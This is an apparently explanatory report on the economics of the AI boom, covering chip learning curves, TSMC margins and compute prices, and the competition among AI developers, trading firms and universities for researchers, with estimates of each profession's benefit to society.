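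This estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how learning spreads. The rate was 4.5% when Goldberg and colleagues assumed that each foundry learned only from its own output of the same technology. It rose to 12.4% when they let experience with one technology help with another, and to 22.3% when they also let foundries learn from other countries.

The last step relies on the prices that latecomers charged. Chinese foundries, for example, entered the market for 90-nanometre chips charging less than foundries in Taiwan and Japan, and in the model part of that gap comes from knowledge gained from the pioneers. The model accounts for wage differences and constant subsidies, but the researchers can't rule out that China subsidised the early stage of production. Some of the spillover may also come from ASML selling better machines to everyone, which is a real benefit but isn't quite learning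 by doing.

Studies disagree about how well experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found a marginal effect in only two of seven DRAM generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found widespread carryover in EPROMs, an older type of memory that keeps its contents without power. Experience can at least carry over between factories within one company. During early production, TSMC's first Arizona plant had yields about four percentage points higher than comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024).

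### Does more output really cause lower costs?

A learning curve could also appear because chips get cheaper for some other reason and people then buy more of them. Military production in the Second World War is a cleaner test, because armies bought weapons to fight the war rather than because prices had fallen. According to Our World in Data, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied this production and found that prices fell faster as output surged and more slowly once demand shrank. They estimated that experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, and a steady trend over time for the other half. If chips are similar, the usual learning rates overstate how much extra orders reduce costs.

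Research spending tends to grow with output, so a learning curve that includes only output credits the results of research to experience, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains. The effects of research and experience are especially hard to separate in semiconductors. Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields and was not a by-product of volume. A factory that makes more wafers may learn little unless it assigns engineers to study the faulty ones.

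These results are also hard to apply to 2026 because Irwin and Klenow's method infers costs from prices, which works only if firms have spare capacity. They thought this assumption reasonable because chip factories as a whole ran at 43% to 78% of capacity between 1978 and 1992. Memory factories now run at full capacity, and DRAM prices almost tripled in half a year. A learning curve fitted to those prices would wrongly show production costs rising as manufacturers gained experience.

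### Does a bigger market attract more research?

Induced innovation is the idea that companies do more research on products with bigger markets. In the best-known test, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) examined how the development of new drugs responded to changes in the age of the US population, which drug companies can't influence. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and the market for drugs that young people take shrank. A 1% larger potential market led to roughly 4% to 6% more new drugs in that category.

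That number is probably too high for chips. A drug company can switch its research from one disease to another, so some of the growth in one category may come at the expense of others. Counting new drugs also treats a breakthrough the same as a slight variation, but for accelerators the size of the improvement matters. And if experienced chip engineers are scarce, part of any increase in research budgets goes into higher pay.

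Lasting demand still plausibly speeds up hardware progress, most clearly through chip design. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and OpenAI now does too, with Jalapeño. A custom chip costs a great deal to design, so a company needs to use very large numbers of them to recover that cost.

Manufacturing technology responds more slowly. Chips made with A14, TSMC's next major process, should run 10% to 15% faster than those made with today's 2-nanometre process at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. When TSMC announced A14 in April 2025, it planned to begin production in 2028, and a year and a half of extraordinary demand hasn't changed that date. According to 张, TSMC also won't adopt ASML's newest type of lithography machine until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and affordable enough for mass production.

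In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose 12% from the previous quarter, while its operating expenses, which include research, rose only about 5%. One quarter proves little, but these figures are also consistent with a research schedule that depends more on engineering than on funding. The boom could still bring forward the processes after A14, which are at an earlier stage of development.

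### Has the boom made computing cheaper?

The performance that a dollar buys in AI accelerators doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 41% a year, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Most of this improvement came before the current boom.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has been tripling annually in recent years, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70%. If both trends are steady, each dollar buys roughly 1.8 times as much computing as a year earlier, but this overstates the gain because AI has been taking a growing share of the spending. If spending on AI alone doubled each year, the gain per dollar would be about 50%, close to the old trend. In both cases, hardware seems to have kept improving during the boom, but this doesn't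 show that the boom sped up the improvement.

In 2026, however, rising rents made the same work more expensive, even on better hardware. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many calculations per second as an H100 at the same numerical precision. Between January and late April, the rise in B200 rents increased the price of an hour of H100-level computing on a B200 from about $1.30 to about $2.20.

Part of the difference went to suppliers. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025), and 66.4% a year later. If TSMC had earned the earlier margin on the same costs, its customers would have paid about 17% less, or some $8 billion in that quarter. TSMC attributed the margin's rise in the second quarter of 2026 mainly to cost improvements and fuller factories. Learning by doing should lower costs, but TSMC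 kept much of the benefit. Memory makers gained far more because their prices rose steeply.

So for now, the shortage and supplier margins have cancelled out the gain, at least for people who rent or buy at current prices. They will benefit from lower production costs when suppliers have to compete for orders again, probably in 2028 or later. TSMC is trying to limit its rivals' opportunities to win business. It is in talks about Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's group of companies, which is a TSMC customer, and insists on running any plant they share.

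### Who gains, and who would rather it didn't happen

If the new factories open on schedule, chips should become cheaper for nearly everyone who buys them later, including hospitals, university laboratories, carmakers and AI developers that had nothing to do with the boom. Phone makers would benefit from more DRAM and from TSMC's experience with processes that are also used to make phone chips. They would gain less from better stacking of HBM, which phones don't need.

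Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper computing for AI: more people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the "access effect"), and each developer can train a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). A university group can then train a model that only a large company could afford a few years earlier, while the large company moves further ahead.

Better chips are only part of why training gets cheaper. Training a model to recognise images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, about 200 times less. At the usual pace, chips would have become four times better value over those four years. Better algorithms were halving the computing needed for this task every nine months, which reduces it about 40-fold over the same period. Together, these would cut the cost about 160-fold, not far from the actual fall, and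 better algorithms account for most of it.

The same factories are a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe. Large developers can use cheaper computing to reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and the access effect later makes those capabilities available to people with less money and perhaps less care. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time in between to build defences, for example by having the leading models find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. That works less well in areas such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. It is unclear how much sooner extra chips make advanced AI arrive, since developers might have found other ways to progress.

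### What happens if demand falls

Factories that chipmakers start building in 2026 will sell most of their output after 2028, when AI companies may want fewer chips than they expect today. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, according to The Straits Times. Wong said this could happen if funding became more expensive or AI developers slowed their work on new models.

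Once a factory exists, its owner does best to keep it running as long as chips sell for more than they cost to make, even if sales never recover the cost of building it. A fairly small fall in demand can therefore cause a large fall in price, just as a small shortage caused a large rise. Memory makers, for example, expanded during the pandemic, lost billions when demand for phones and PCs dropped, and cut investment in 2023. Those cuts probably made the current shortage worse.

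TSMC looks less exposed to a fall in demand than its record capital budget suggests. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, notes that TSMC's capital spending has mostly been 30% to 50% of revenue since 2009, with a peak above that range. If TSMC meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $176 billion, and capital spending will be around 35% of that. TSMC can also finish a building and wait to install the machines, which make up most of the cost. It has said the timing of its Arizona expansion will depend on the market.

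Long contracts protect suppliers too, if the customers can pay. A developer with contracts like Anthropic's would probably keep running its chips, or sublet them, because it would owe most of the money whether or not it used them. SK Group's deal with Nvidia offers less protection because it is only a letter of intent.

A glut would be good for most buyers. Memory makers could move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, and cheap phones might become worth making again. Start-ups, universities and any AI developer that still wanted to expand could rent accelerators at prices too low to recover what cloud providers paid for them. If the glut began because some AI developers had chosen to slow down, those low prices would help their rivals expand.

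## How AI developers draw researchers from physics, finance and universities

Experienced AI researchers take years to train, so to add staff quickly, developers hire people who learned mathematics, statistics or programming for some other purpose. Many come from computer science departments. Others are physicists, mathematicians or "quants", who build mathematical models for financial trading firms.

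### Why extra money raises pay first

Suppose AI developers together employ 1,000 experienced researchers and raise their pay budget by 50%. If they can find only 100 more people in the first year, average pay rises by about 36%, and nearly three-quarters of the extra money goes to the original 1,000. If the higher pay attracts a total of 400 new people over several years, average pay is only about 7% above where it began, and most of the extra money goes to the new researchers.

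*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that when the US government spent more on research, scientists' and engineers' pay rose significantly. Most research spending goes to salaries. The study compared federal spending between 1968 and 1994 with the pay that scientists and engineers reported in the Current Population Survey, a large survey of US households. Pay rose especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did much of the defence work. According to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a magazine-style account of the study, there was no such rise for civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. This difference makes a general boom in engineering a less likely explanation.

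Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30 to 50% too high because they count higher pay as more research. If so, roughly a quarter to a third of the extra spending bought no additional research. Companies without federal money also had to pay their engineers more, so the spending displaced some private research.

AI developers' budgets have grown much faster than the US government's did in the 1980s, which should push more of the money into pay. But unlike the government, AI developers recruit worldwide and from neighbouring fields, and a physicist who can already program may become useful within months. Because such moves add AI researchers without changing the total number of scientists, the supply of AI researchers is more elastic than the supply of scientists, which should limit the rise in pay.

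Training more scientists depends on universities. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that US policymakers had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would respond by training more. At the 63 North American computing departments that the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* follows over time, doctoral applications rose 78% between 2022 and 2025, to about 35,500. Yet these departments enrolled only 1,446 new computer science doctoral students in 2025, 15% fewer than the year before. One student can apply to a dozen departments, so interest may have grown less than applications. Still, a shortage of places, funding or visas seems to be limiting enrolment, rather than a lack of applicants.

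The same departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, because they had admitted an unusually large number of students between 2020 and 2022. The smaller 2025 intake will graduate around 2030. Engineering has gone through similar cycles, in which rising pay attracts students who graduate together several years later, when employers may want fewer of them.

### Pay and equity

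In July 2025 Meta began offering researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Fortune (2026) mentions reports of offers in the billions. Packages of this size usually pay out over several years, largely in shares. The offers went to people who already worked on frontier models and drew no one directly from physics departments, but they raised the pay other AI researchers could ask for. Young AI companies struggled to match them, and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta.

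The best pay data on less exceptional researchers come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which links publication records to US Census data on employers and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. It counts people as AI researchers if they published most often on AI and closely related topics.

The top 1% of these researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Over the same period, pay for the top 1% at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures include shares once an employee fully owns them, but leave out unexercised options and later gains in share prices, so they are probably too low.

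Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. This is fairer than comparing people who left with people who stayed, because both groups chose to change jobs. Those who went to industry ended up earning 63% more, while the difference among scientists in all fields was 23%.

These data end before ChatGPT's release. Later figures come mostly from recruiters and the press, and they cover trading firms more often than AI developers. The table uses Bloomberg reports carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) and The Business Times (*Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (*The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses*), and a Korean summary of the pay race in Herald Business (*A $1M starting salary?*).

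| Reported | Employer | For whom | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Meta | leading AI researchers | up to hundreds of millions of dollars in total | *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* |
| August 2025 | trading firms | entry-level quants | base salary up to $300,000, plus bonus | Advisor Perspectives |
| August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | recruits from trading | base salary of $200,000, plus shares | Advisor Perspectives |
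| December 2025 | OpenAI | participants in an early-career programme | $18,300 a month, or about $220,000 a year | Herald Business |
| July 2026 | leading trading firms | new graduates and PhDs | usually $350,000 to $500,000 in total, rarely up to $1.5 million | Hindustan Times |
| October 2026 | trading firms | new PhDs in machine learning and related fields | usually $450,000 to $650,000 in total, up to $800,000 | The Business Times |

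The trading-firm rows do not show how fast pay rose, because the 2025 figure leaves out bonuses and the 2026 figures include them. Herald Business describes starting packages above $1 million as common. The Journal's own report puts the usual range at half that or less, and attributes the $1.5 million figure to a headhunter who had rarely seen such offers.

AI developers often use shares to close the pay gap. Granting shares takes no cash up front, so a developer whose valuation is rising can offer more without earning more. Noam Brown, a former quant who became a leading researcher at OpenAI, said in 2025 that recruits from trading no longer had to take a pay cut. Daniel Wu, who graduated from Stanford in 2021, told the Journal that he chose a trading firm over AI developers partly because it paid best at the time. Most of his peers now accept offers from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.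 Both accounts are anecdotal, and Brown was trying to recruit people when he gave his.

Trading firms' contracts often bar departing staff from working for a competitor for a while. These clauses rarely stop a quant from joining an AI developer, because the two companies don't compete directly and California, where most large developers are based, largely prohibits such agreements. A quant may therefore find it easier to move to Anthropic than to another trading firm.

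### Computing power and prestige

A researcher who wants to study large models needs far more chips than a typical university grant can buy. A developer's chip purchases help it hire these researchers because they give them more chips to work with and raise chip prices for the universities that might otherwise employ them.

Trading firms also attract researchers with computing power. In *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, McMurray treats a firm's computing power as a measure of how interesting it is to work for. Charles Martinez, who runs academic outreach at the London trading firm G-Research, says its researchers can test whatever they want because it has so much computing power. It is hard to tell how much computing power matters compared with pay, since the employers with the most chips also tend to pay the most.

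AI developers and trading firms differ in the prestige they offer researchers. Martinez admits that a friend at OpenAI can talk about new work, while a researcher at G-Research has to keep quiet. Davies argues in *Elite quant finance students are on $800k* that frontier developers can offer the feeling of taking part in a scientific revolution, which trading firms struggle to match however much they pay. Charles Guo, who left the trading firm Jane Street for Anthropic in 2025, said he moved because AI was going to change a great deal and it seemed important to be involved.

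Some recruits may be disappointed. Agustin Lebron, a former Jane Street trader, suspects that many who join to build world-changing AI will end up working on how to sell things through advertisements. In June 2026, Iain Dunning, who runs AI research at the trading firm Hudson River Trading, said that AI developers had become less of a threat in recruitment because they now resembled big technology companies (McMurray, *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left*). Dunning competes with them for recruits, so his remark is partly meant to attract candidates.

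### Students who choose machine learning first

Counts of people leaving physics exclude the many who might have become physicists but never entered the field, such as students who choose a doctorate in machine learning instead. The effect on physics is much the same as if they had left.

US universities awarded 17% more master's degrees in AI software fields in 2024 than in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Computer science enrolment at four-year universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025. A growing share of computer science students may be choosing AI, though the two figures cover different years and degree levels.

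Employers try to reach these students early. Trading firms sponsor school mathematics competitions. Laura Zhang, a student at MIT, told the Journal that she first heard of quantitative trading at one. Technology companies sponsor research conferences, where doctoral students present their first papers.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, measured how much one conference paper changes a career. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes referees' scores even for rejected papers, which let them compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories.

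An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate). Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join the large companies and women more likely to take permanent-track university posts.

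The comparison assumes that similar authors would have had similar careers if the referees had decided differently. If so, companies were competing hard enough for young researchers that one partly random signal of quality could redirect some of them. The study doesn't cover moves to OpenAI or Anthropic, and it ends before the 2025 pay race.

### Researchers who stay but change topic

A physicist can also take up AI without leaving the physics department. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop where astronomers, chemists, materials scientists, mathematicians and physicists discussed combining AI with their fields. It calls for universities to hire and support more researchers who do both. Some of these researchers apply AI to old problems, such as sorting data from particle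 accelerators. Others use ideas from physics or mathematics to explain how AI models behave, which is closer to what frontier developers do.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked researchers' changes of topic, but only within computer science. They sorted 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 into AI, systems (such as networks, databases and hardware) and theory. They labelled each author by the area that accounted for most of that author's papers each year, and counted a migration when the label changed between one year with publications and the next. Someone with three systems papers in 2016, nothing in 2017 and two AI papers in 2018 would count as moving from systems to AI in 2018.

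The study found 918,862 changes of field label among 3.7 million authors with at least two papers, and 53.8% of these changes ended in AI. That share is less dramatic than it sounds, because arrivals in AI could make up as much as half of all changes even if an equal number of changes led out of AI. Arrivals exceeded departures by at least about 70,000 over 36 years, and by more if many authors switched between systems and theory. Some of these authors changed label several times, and others may have published one unusual paper in a year when they published little else.

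Lu and colleagues link researchers' movement into AI to three breakthroughs: the image-recognition model AlexNet (2012), the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models (2017), and large language models. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025, which fits their account. But AI gained more authors than it lost in every year they studied, including the two decades before AlexNet. Their yearly measure of inflow also counts newcomers whose first label is AI, so it could rise because of new students even if no established researcher changed topic. They don't estimate how many people would have moved without the breakthroughs.

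They also describe the typical migrant as a moderately successful researcher in mid-career. In their statistical model, the chance of moving into AI peaks at "age 31.8", for researchers who have published more than about 82% of their peers. But they define age as the number of years since a researcher's first publication, which would put the peak in a researcher's fifties, too late to count as mid-career. Either the definition or the description seems to be wrong, so this finding is a poor guide to whom developers attract.

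The study can't show movement from physics or finance. It counts a physicist whose first computer science paper is about AI as a newcomer, and it omits quants who never publish. A change of topic also doesn't imply a change of employer. The study counts a professor who turns to AI as a migrant even if they stay at the same university, and an AI professor who joins Anthropic and stops publishing drops out of the data.

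### How many people have moved

Most data on researchers' moves cover people leaving universities. For physics, *Physics Doctorates* (Mulvey and Pold, 2019) reports on an American Institute of Physics (AIP) survey that asks new PhDs about their first job.

| Who | What it measures | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the US | share working outside universities | 48% in 2001 | 68% in 2019 | Akcigit and colleagues |
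| AI researchers under 40 at US universities | share leaving for industry each year | 4.4% in 2010 | 6.6% in 2021 | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Computer science PhDs who had published at conferences | share in universities three years after graduating | 61% in 2005 | 47% in 2020 | Miserocchi and colleagues |
| The same PhDs | share at the six large technology companies | 5% in 2005 | 11% in 2020 | Miserocchi and colleagues |
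| New computing PhDs in the US with known jobs | share going to industry | 60.4% in 2020 | 61.4% in 2025 | Computing Research Association |
| New physics PhDs in the US | share taking a postdoc | 67% in 2004 | 45% for the class of 2016 | Mulvey and Pold |

The departure rates include postdocs and doctoral students on a university payroll, so they don't mean that 6.6% of young professors left each year. Across all ages, the rate rose from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. About 30% of those who left returned to a university within five years.

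The AI boom since 2022 barely shows in the share of new computing PhDs who enter industry. That share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, when developers were already expanding quickly, and recovered in 2025. A general slowdown in technology hiring could explain the dip. Departments awarded about 50% more doctorates in 2025 than in 2020, so the number of new PhDs entering industry grew much more than the share suggests. The 2025 figures exclude more than a quarter of new PhDs because departments didn't know what jobs they had taken. The survey behind these figures also misses some departments, since on average 73% of those it asks in the US reply, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

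Stanford HAI reports that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% went to universities. It describes industry's share as flat since 2022 and attributes all the growth in AI PhDs, 22% over two years, to universities. These claims can't both be exactly right, because if industry's share had stayed flat while the total grew, the number entering industry would also have grown. Probably the number stayed flat, rather than the share. Either way, these figures don't show universities losing a growing share of new AI PhDs in the first two years after ChatGPT.

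#### Physics and mathematics

The decline in physics postdocs began long before frontier developers were hiring in large numbers, as more new PhDs took potentially permanent jobs instead. *Physics Doctorates Initial Employment* (Mulvey, 2014) reports that most of these jobs were in the private sector for the classes of 2011 and 2012. The private sector includes everything from semiconductor companies to banks, so this is evidence that physicists left universities, but not that they went into AI.

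AIP's *First Job for Doctorate Physicists Tends to Set Course for Career* (2018) reports that physicists rarely moved between broad sectors in the ten years after their doctorate. If that still holds, a physicist who starts at an AI developer is unlikely to return to a university.

Physics and AI work have also become harder to tell apart. A later AIP survey found that recent physics graduates were both using AI tools at work and helping to build them, according to APS News' *AIP report* (2025). Someone who builds an AI tool for a laser manufacturer might be counted as a physicist, an engineer or an AI developer, depending on the classification used.

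The evidence on mathematicians and physicists for 2025 and 2026 is mostly anecdotal. Lai, a trading-firm researcher interviewed by the Journal, estimated that about a third of the people in his doctoral research group went into trading and a similar share into technology. Jeremy Mardon, a theoretical physicist who had studied dark matter, left physics for the trading firm G-Research, then moved a decade later to BeyondMath, a start-up that trains AI models on the laws of physics.

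#### Finance

In June 2025 Anthropic invited about 150 quants to a rooftop bar in Manhattan to persuade them to apply, and OpenAI and Perplexity ran similar campaigns. Mike Doonan, a technology recruiter, estimated that requests from AI and software companies for people with a trading background had risen 40 to 50% over 12 to 18 months. Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes, found that firms including Jane Street and Citadel Securities had lost quants to AI companies over the previous year. Bloomberg's report names a few of them but gives no total.

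Trading firms also recruit from AI laboratories. In May 2025, Dunning publicly invited researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic to apply to Hudson River Trading. By September 2026, Citadel was looking to hire quants from AI laboratories, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push*. Trading firms are also paying to train more researchers. G-Research funds 43 doctoral students at British universities, and Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

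These reports show that the two industries recruit from each other, but not which one gains more people. Invitations and job adverts are easier to count than resignations, and recruiters benefit when employers believe that competition is fierce.

### How much of this frontier developers cause

Much of the movement from universities to industry came before today's frontier developers were large. By 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, 68% of US AI researchers already worked in industry. Google and Meta were hiring then, but so were companies that wanted AI for advertising, online shopping or medical imaging.

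Akcigit and colleagues link a further acceleration to the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. After that year, the share of young university researchers leaving each year for "incumbents", companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 staff, rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share leaving for other companies stayed at 2.6%. Google was founded in 1998 and would have turned 20 in 2018, so part of the increase may come from Google moving into the incumbent group, unless its age in the Census data is different. Meta would have been too young throughout the period to count as an incumbent.

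A shortage of academic jobs pushes researchers out of universities regardless of what AI developers do. The median computing programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates per permanent-track professor in 2025. At that rate, a professor trains 13 or 14 PhDs over a 30-year career, and only one of them can take over the professor's job. Unless departments grow quickly, most of the others have to work elsewhere. AI developers therefore affect which jobs these graduates take more than whether they leave.

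Research funding also affects whether researchers stay in academia, separately from recruitment by AI developers. AAU, an association of US research universities, describes a March 2025 survey of 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories. Respondents rated how likely they were to stay in academia, and how likely they would have thought it six months earlier, before the new US administration disrupted research programmes. Fewer now expected to stay. Respondents may have misremembered their earlier views, and some who expect to leave may stay. But few biomedical researchers are obvious recruits for a frontier AI developer, so the survey suggests that policy alone can make academic careers less attractive.

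Immigration rules affect the supply of AI researchers. At least half of the computer science doctorates that US and Canadian departments reported for 2025 went to students from abroad. About 93% of new PhDs from US universities took their first job in the United States, counting only those whose location was known. According to Akcigit and colleagues, researchers born in China and India accounted for about a third of the growth in US industry's AI workforce between the 2000s and the 2010s. If fewer foreign students could come or stay, developers would have to compete harder for the remaining researchers. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons total master's enrolment in computer science fell by about 26% in 2025.

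The case that frontier developers had a large effect is strongest for top pay since 2025 and for the quants and senior researchers they approached individually. It is weaker for the long decline in academic careers, which began earlier and extends to fields they rarely recruit from. Even where a developer clearly hired someone, a rival might have hired that person if the developer had not.

### Do AI systems reduce the need for researchers?

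AI systems now write much of developers' code and do a growing part of their research. This could reduce demand for researchers or increase it. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the time on each project writing code and the rest choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI takes over all the coding, the same researcher can run two and a half times as many projects. A developer would then need 60% fewer researchers to run the same number of projects, but 60% more to run four times as many.

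The supply of chips affects how much AI developers gain from hiring people who can run experiments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have been quadrupling their computing power each year, which would let them run four times as many experiments if each used as much computing as before. But if the computing needed for each experiment grows as fast as the supply of chips, they can't run more experiments, and people who can run them faster are less valuable to these companies.

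Judging by pay, demand for the most sought-after researchers hadn't fallen by autumn 2026. In October, trading firms were still paying new machine-learning PhDs $450,000 or more, and both the firms and journalists cited competition from AI developers as a reason. That evidence covers only a small elite, and a developer could pay more for a few people with excellent judgement while hiring fewer ordinary programmers.

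New bachelor's enrolment in computer science fell 12.9% in 2025 at the departments that the Computing Research Association follows, perhaps because students expect AI to take over entry-level programming. New doctoral enrolment fell by a similar share even though applications had risen steeply, so students had not lost interest in research careers. Most applicants would have applied in late 2024, when AI systems could do far less research than they can now. If the systems also learn to choose good experiments, demand for researchers could fall before the students who enrolled in 2025 finish their doctorates.

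## What other fields lose or gain when their people move to AI

When a physicist leaves a university for an AI developer, physics loses the discoveries and teaching that person would have contributed. Society may still gain, depending on what the person's work is worth in each job, including to people who never pay for it. The value to those people is the job's externality, which is negative if the work harms them on balance.

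Suppose a physicist earns $100,000 a year, and the research gives other people another $500,000 of benefit that they don't pay for. An AI developer then offers the physicist $300,000. If employers pay roughly what the work is worth to them, the physicist's work is worth $200,000 more to the new employer than to the old one. Society gains from the move if the new job gives other people more than $300,000 of unpaid benefit, and loses if it gives them less. In general, society loses only if the unpaid benefit to others falls by more than the salary rises. Salaries alone can't show whether that happens, because they don't include the unpaid benefit of either job.

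### Creating wealth and capturing it

In 1990 the economist William Baumol argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people find worth doing. In ancient Rome, a man of standing could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or political office, but not from trade or manufacturing. Enterprising Romans therefore put much of their effort into acquiring existing wealth.

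Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) why the most talented people respond so strongly to such rewards. Talented people choose work where being slightly better than others pays much more, which happens when one person can apply a skill across a very large market and keep a good part of the proceeds. A trader with slightly better forecasts can use them on billions of dollars, while a slightly better physics lecturer can still teach only one class at a time.

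AI research now resembles trading in that a small improvement can be worth millions of dollars. A researcher who found a way for Anthropic to do the same research and training with 1% less computing power would have saved it at least $59 million in the first half of 2026, which helps explain pay that no university could justify.

People can profit by creating wealth or by capturing other people's. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny found that economies grew faster in countries where more students chose engineering, and more slowly where more chose law. This is weak evidence about causes, since fast growth may itself increase a country's need for engineers.

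AI development probably both creates wealth and captures it from others. A training method that everyone eventually copies creates wealth, but releasing a product a month before a rival mostly moves customers from one company to another. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) lists such "business stealing" among the effects that have made innovation's value to society hard to calculate. It also lists imitation, which works in the opposite direction.

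### Estimates for research, teaching and finance

The most detailed comparison of professions is Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl's *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2017), a study of how income tax affects career choice. The economists collected published estimates of each profession's external benefit. The table uses figures from their 2015 draft for the United States in 2005. The last column is the external benefit divided by the profession's total income.

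| Profession | External benefit, as a share of all income | Profession's share of all income | External benefit per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (professors and scientists), main estimate | +16.7% | 1.8% | +$9.30 |
| Research, lower estimates | +2.7% and +5.4% | 1.8% | +$1.50 and +$3.00 |
| School teaching | +7.3% | 3.2% | +$2.30 |
| Engineering and programming | +0.6% | 3.9% | +$0.15 |
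| Law | −0.2% | 2.1% | −$0.10 |
| Finance | −1.4% | 4.3% | −$0.33 |

The main figure for research, 16.7%, is based only on medical research. It uses an estimate of what Americans would have paid for the extra years of life that medical research gave them between 1980 and 2000, which came to about 20% of GDP a year. GDP doesn't include this benefit, so Lockwood and colleagues added it to GDP before calculating its share of the total (0.2 / 1.2 = 16.7%). They assumed that all other research was worth nothing to outsiders, and called this assumption conservative.

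For teaching, they assumed that an extra year of school raises earnings by 10.5%, and subtracted the 3.2% of income that teachers receive. For finance, they used an estimate of how much more investors pay for funds that try to beat the market than they would pay for funds that follow it. They treated the whole difference as waste, because one investor can beat the market only if another falls behind it.

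Lockwood and colleagues describe their figures as highly uncertain, and entered zero wherever they found no usable study. The two lower estimates for research come from studies of the returns to research spending and of universities' effect on the profits of nearby companies. The largest estimate is about six times the smallest. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) still reports little consensus on the size of research's benefits to others.

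Dollar estimates per job are easier to picture but no more reliable. *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used a later draft of the same study to estimate the yearly external benefit at about $950,000 for a researcher, $131,000 for a teacher and −$104,000 for someone in finance. The figure for researchers looks too high because 80,000 Hours assumed that they earn 1.1% of all income, while the draft's own calculations imply about 1.9%. Using 1.9% would reduce the benefit to about $560,000.

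These are also averages, and the relevant measure for recruitment is the marginal effect of one person leaving. In a large, established field, the best projects usually go ahead even if one person leaves, so the field probably loses less than the average suggests.

The table is even harder to apply to AI because it has no separate values for physics or mathematics, the sciences from which developers are most likely to recruit. A scientist who moves to an AI developer could also count as either a researcher, with $9.30 of external benefit per dollar of pay, or a programmer, with 15 cents. Neither figure includes the risks of advanced AI, which could make the external benefit negative.

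The difference in sign between science and finance is more informative than any single estimate. Every estimate of research's effect on other people is positive, and the one for finance is negative. On these figures, a quant who earns $500,000 costs other people about $160,000 a year, so society could gain from the quant's move to AI even if the new job did nothing for other people. A scientist's new job would have to make up for the benefits other people lost when the scientist left research.

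### The case for finance

The estimate for finance leaves out useful work that traders do. When share prices reflect companies' real prospects, investors can direct money to the better ones. Market makers, firms that are always ready to buy and sell, let a pension fund sell its shares quickly without a large loss. Funds that follow the market also rely on other investors to work out what companies are worth. Part of what Lockwood and colleagues count as waste therefore pays for research that these funds use for free.

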